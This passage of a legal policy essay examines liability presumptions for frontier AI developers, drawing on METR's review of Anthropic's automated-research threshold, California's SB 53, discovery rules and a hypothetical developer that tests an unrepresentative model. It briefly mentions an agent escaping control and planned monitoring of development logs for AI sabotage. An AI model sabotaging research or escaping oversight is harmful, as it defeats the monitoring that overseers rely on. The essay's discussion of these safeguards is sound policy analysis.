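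A claimant could fairly ask why it took eleven months to notice a gap in the filters. But if developers automatically lost the presumption for every lapse they disclosed, they would look less hard for lapses and disclose fewer. Mowshowitz, who criticizes much of the report, thought moderately better of the company because it had revealed so much voluntarily. The EPA's approach, in which the deadline for correcting a problem runs from its discovery, would suit AI too. A developer that missed the deadline would lose the presumption, and one that took unreasonably long to discover the problem would have to defend the delay to the jury.

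A developer's failure to take a precaution that was worth its cost should never automatically defeat the presumption. Proving that failure is the same as proving negligence under Learned Hand's formula, so the evidence should be weighed at trial.

Foreseeable risks that the framework omits need a different rule. If a framework covers weapons and cyberattacks but not loss of control, the developer cannot point to adherence when an agent escapes. The simplest rule is to limit the presumption to risks the framework addressed, just as conformity with a European harmonised standard counts only for the obligations the standard covers. Developers would object that no document can list every risk. They could still argue that the risk was unforeseeable, but without relying on the presumption.

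### METR and Anthropic's threshold

The best outside evidence about how a company applied its own framework comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic, which concern the threshold for automated AI research in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace it had sustained before AI contributed much to the work, and the increase plausibly comes from AI.

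Anthropic regards this threshold as an early warning, so crossing it does not mean disaster is close. But its policy lists measures it plans to complete by the time its models reach the threshold, including logs of all critical AI development and automated searches of those logs for sabotage or security threats. If Anthropic recognizes three months late that its models have reached the threshold, these measures may also be delayed by three months.

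METR (2026) had already concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that this risk was very low. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much.

In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ..." METR also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic considered this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from one of Anthropic's indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

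In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold by then.

METR based its view on unusually good access. From August 12 to October 29, Anthropic gave METR's staff internal metrics on how it trains its models, figures on computing power, scores for unreleased models, and forecasts, according to a list quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR also held about fifteen interviews, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). However, Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. Partway through, Anthropic also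 dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

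Whether those figures meet the threshold depends on how it is read. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. That is enough if AI only has to be the main reason the pace doubled, but not if AI has to have caused a doubling by itself. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Early in November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on November 10 it announced that it had.

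Nobody outside the company can check most of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the material could help other developers move faster.

In a lawsuit, METR's review should reopen the question of whether Anthropic followed its policy, but it shouldn't settle it, because the threshold is unclear, the estimates are uncertain, and both sides agreed that the risk was low. The case would have been easy if the policy had required the safeguards unless the company could rule out that research had doubled in speed, since according to the private report, research was plausibly already going more than twice as fast.

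### Should the harm itself count?

Many people will feel that sixty deaths are the best possible evidence that the company managed its risks badly. The invented figures used earlier suggest that the deaths count for something. In those examples, learning that a developer had followed its framework raised the chance that it was careful from 50% to 60%. A careful developer's model had a 0.2% chance of causing a disaster and a careless one's had a 0.3% chance. Out of 100 developers that followed their frameworks, 60 would be careful and 40 careless, and the expected number of disasters would be the same in each group:

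60 × 0.2% = 40 × 0.3% = 0.12.

A disaster therefore brings the chance that the developer was careful back down to 50%, exactly canceling the benefit of adherence.

Harm is stronger evidence of carelessness when it reveals that the model had an ability the tests missed. Suppose careful developers' tests miss a dangerous ability 10% of the time and careless developers' tests miss it 60% of the time. If the models of the same 100 developers all had the ability, 6 of the 60 careful developers and 24 of the 40 careless ones would have missed it. Only 20% of the developers who missed it would be careful.

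The opposing argument is that careful companies also have disasters, so a negligence rule that treats a disaster as proof of carelessness amounts to strict liability. Jurors are also prone to hindsight bias, so telling them that the disaster is evidence of carelessness would lead them to count it twice.

The best compromise is to require disclosure after a catastrophe of the kind the framework was meant to prevent. The developer would have to disclose its test records, warnings and release decision before it could rely on the presumption, and the jury would judge what the records showed. Beyond triggering disclosure, the harm would count against the developer only where a court could infer fault from the accident itself.

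### Defeating the presumption or reopening the question

Developers want few breaches to defeat the presumption automatically, so that a trivial lapse doesn't end their protection. Claimants answer that if the presumption survives serious breaches, it rewards companies for writing promises even when they don't keep them. The table sets out a compromise in which the presumption ends automatically only for conduct that the developer controlled and that an outsider can check without judging the quality of the developer's science.

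| Evidence | What it attacks | Suggested effect |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant test skipped, or finished after release | Adherence | No presumption |
| Required safeguard missing at release | Adherence | No presumption |
| Important exception that the developer hid | Adherence | No presumption |
| Important exception that it recorded and disclosed | Adherence | Reopens the question |
| Specific warning that nobody answered | Adequacy | Reopens the question |
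| Tests too weak to find the ability | Adequacy | Reopens the question |
| Known incident uncorrected after the deadline | Adequacy | No presumption |
| Worthwhile precaution not taken | Adequacy | Reopens the question |
| Foreseeable risk missing from the framework | Scope | Presumption does not cover that risk |
| The harm itself | Adequacy | Requires disclosure |

Once the question is reopened, the presumption stops helping the developer, and the jury decides on all the evidence by the ordinary standard. This amounts to a Thayer presumption for everything the law doesn't treat as an outright defeat. Lawmakers who want to give developers more protection could require clear and convincing evidence of the items that reopen the question.

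An unanswered warning is the hardest case to decide. One could argue that it should defeat a claim of adherence outright, because silence is easy to prove and easy to avoid. However, managers would then send a standard reply to every warning without addressing its substance. A jury can tell a real answer from an empty one, which is a reason to let jurors weigh the response instead of making silence an automatic defeat.

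### SB 53's rule on false statements

A developer's materially false or misleading statements about safety should defeat a presumption, and SB 53 already punishes them. Section 22757.12, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12*, bars all frontier developers from making such statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making them about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. "Materially" excludes trivial errors, and "misleading" covers statements that are literally true but leave a false impression.

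The rule exempts statements that a developer made in good faith, but only if they were also "reasonable under the circumstances." An executive who sincerely believes that the company ran every test, but never asked anyone, falls outside the exception if a reasonable executive would have asked. The exception protects a company whose sensible claim turns out to be wrong. This is fair because developers would otherwise be safest saying as little as possible.

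After the Midas Project's complaint, OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. If OpenAI misread its framework, that statement was false, and whether it was unlawful would depend on the law's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. OpenAI could point to its advisory group's judgment and to its safety report, where it explained its reading when it released the model. The state could reply that a company that calls its own rule ambiguous, and has no definitive test for the relevant ability, should have expressed less confidence.

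A court would also have to decide whether OpenAI's explanation in the safety report clarified its framework or changed it. If a clarification removes a safeguard that the framework had required, it is a modification, and SB 53's rules on changing a framework apply.

The rule is harder to apply to the gap between Anthropic's public and private statements in August. The public statement matched the company's central estimate but left out its uncertainty. METR thought readers deserved a better description, a much milder criticism than calling the statement false. The ban on misstatements about compliance covers only the framework that SB 53 requires, which Anthropic keeps separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The wider ban covers statements about "catastrophic risk" as the statute defines it, and faster AI research is at most an indirect cause of such harm.

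Injured people cannot collect a penalty under the rule, but a legislature could make a violation defeat the presumption. A developer that made a materially false statement about its tests, outside the good-faith exception, would then lose the presumption for the model concerned. It is hard to see a good argument against this, since a developer that misleads the public about its tests undermines the public disclosure that is supposed to keep developers honest about their frameworks.

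### Who holds the proof

The developer holds nearly all the evidence described so far. The public can see the framework and a summary of the tests, but the warnings, the full results and the discussions before release are private. A rebuttable presumption is therefore fair only to the extent that the opponent has a chance of obtaining those records.

The strongest tool is discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's relevant documents and question its witnesses under oath. The families must first survive a motion to dismiss by describing a plausible case without having seen the files. Developers will claim trade secrets, and courts usually respond by letting only the lawyers and experts see the most sensitive documents. Conversations with the company's lawyers stay private, and so may an internal investigation that lawyers ran to give legal advice,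 but a company can't hide a bad test result by sending it to a lawyer.

Other bodies have weaker powers to obtain evidence. After METR's assessment came out, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted text. The company refused on December 4, 2026. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, wrote that the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title sent that day, pointed out that these reasons for not publishing the text did not justify withholding it from a committee that would receive it in confidence. He gave the company until December 11. A court would probably make the same distinction and, unlike the committee,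 could enforce an order to disclose the text.

Audit reports can save claimants much of this work, because an auditor has already chosen the important documents. Their value depends on what the auditor could see and publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that the company could veto or redact their review. Anthropic removed nothing, but a favorable review on those terms is still weaker evidence than one by reviewers who had examined the underlying data and could publish freely. A court should therefore ask for the terms of access along with the audit. It should also notice when a company chose not to get a review. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, could have requested an outside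 review of the August report and had not.

Incident reports are useful mainly to regulators. California exempts the reports that developers file with the state from its public records law, so the families could not get them just by asking, though they could demand the developer's own copies in discovery. Many incidents also fall below the reporting threshold, as the Hugging Face attack did in California's view. What must be reported is an open question in Britain too. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister from Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate.

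Whistleblowers can reveal evidence that nobody knew to request. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. It does not protect an engineer who calls a reporter or the families' lawyer. The families would therefore benefit from a whistleblower mostly indirectly, after an investigation became public.

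#### Missing records

Discovery cannot produce documents that no longer exist. SB 53 requires a developer to keep the unredacted versions of its published documents for five years. This requirement covers the framework and the summaries of test results, but not raw test logs, internal warnings or the messages in which managers approved a release.

Once a company can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, it must stop deleting relevant records. If it destroys them anyway, a court may tell jurors they can infer that the records were unfavorable (an "adverse inference"). Federal courts allow this for lost electronic records only if the company meant to deprive its opponent of them. A company that automatically deleted messages after 90 days, long before any disaster, would not normally face this inference.

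That rule makes sense for ordinary businesses, which can't keep everything forever, but it works badly alongside a presumption. A developer could earn credit for a careful process and then keep so few records that nobody could challenge it. A legislature should make record-keeping a condition of the presumption, and require developers to retain test logs, internal warnings, the replies to them and the reasons for each release. A developer without those records would lose the presumption, and nobody would have to prove intent. Storage is cheap, but a serious drawback is that employees may write less candidly if they expect a jury to read their words. Giving developers credit for reasoned replies would reduce that problem but not remove it.

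American courts generally bar claimants from proving negligence by pointing to improvements a company made after a disaster, because companies would otherwise hesitate to make them. If the company in the invented case lengthened its tests after the attack, the families could not offer the change as proof that the old tests were careless. They might still use it to show that longer tests were practical, if the company denied that.

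### A test of the wrong version

Suppose a developer called Tarn promises in its framework to test whether "each model, or a representative version of it" can help with biological weapons. In April it tests a version of its next model, which scores below the danger threshold. It then trains the model further. In May, a staff biologist writes a memo warning that the test used only simple questions and that the later training may have improved the model's laboratory skills. She proposes three weeks of retesting by skilled people. There is no reply on file. Tarn releases the model in June, and the next year an attacker uses it to make a pathogen that kills thirty people.

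Their families would first argue that Tarn did not follow its framework. Testing a slightly earlier version is common. Irregular and Apollo, for example, both tested near-final versions of GPT-5.3-Codex. But if Tarn's later training covered laboratory work, the April version was unrepresentative in the one respect that mattered. A jury that agreed would find that Tarn had broken its framework. Tarn would then have no presumption, and the families would need to prove carelessness by the ordinary standard.

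Suppose the jurors decide that the April version was representative enough when Tarn tested it, and therefore that Tarn followed its framework. After hearing experts on both sides, they are 50% sure that Tarn was careless. They then read the memo. If careless companies are twice as likely as careful ones to leave such a warning unanswered, the odds that Tarn was careless rise from 1:1 to 2:1, and the jurors should be about 67% sure.

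If contrary evidence is enough to end the presumption, the expert's testimony ends it, and the memo leaves no doubt. The jurors then apply the ordinary standard, which is whether carelessness is more likely than not, and a 67% probability is enough for the families to prove it. The families would still have to show that a retest would have revealed the danger and led to safeguards that would have stopped this attacker.

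If the families need clear and convincing evidence, and that means 75% certainty, the same jurors must find for Tarn. The case might not reach them, because the US Supreme Court held in *Anderson v. Liberty Lobby* (1986) that a federal judge deciding whether to end a case before trial must take the higher standard into account. Tarn's lawyers would argue that no reasonable jury could find one unanswered memo and a disputed test clear and convincing.

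That result could change if discovery turned up a message from the manager in charge of the release, who had read the memo, saying there was no time for a retest before the launch. If such a message is three times as likely at a careless company, the odds rise from 2:1 to 6:1, and the jurors should be about 86% sure that Tarn was careless. The families would then prove carelessness under either presumption. Under the stricter one, however, their case would depend on a single message that only Tarn had, and they would lose if Tarn's system had deleted it after 90 days, as it deleted everything else.

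Tarn could have protected itself in May with little effort by answering the memo and comparing the two versions on a sample of harder questions. The comparison might have revealed the danger. Even if it had wrongly found no difference, it would have shown the jury that Tarn took its own expert seriously.

The Attorney General would have a separate claim if Tarn's report at release said without qualification that the model had passed its biological test, because readers would assume Tarn had tested the model it was releasing. Tarn could invoke the good-faith exception by saying it believed the April version was close enough to the released one. That belief would be hard to call reasonable, at least for anyone at Tarn who had read the memo.
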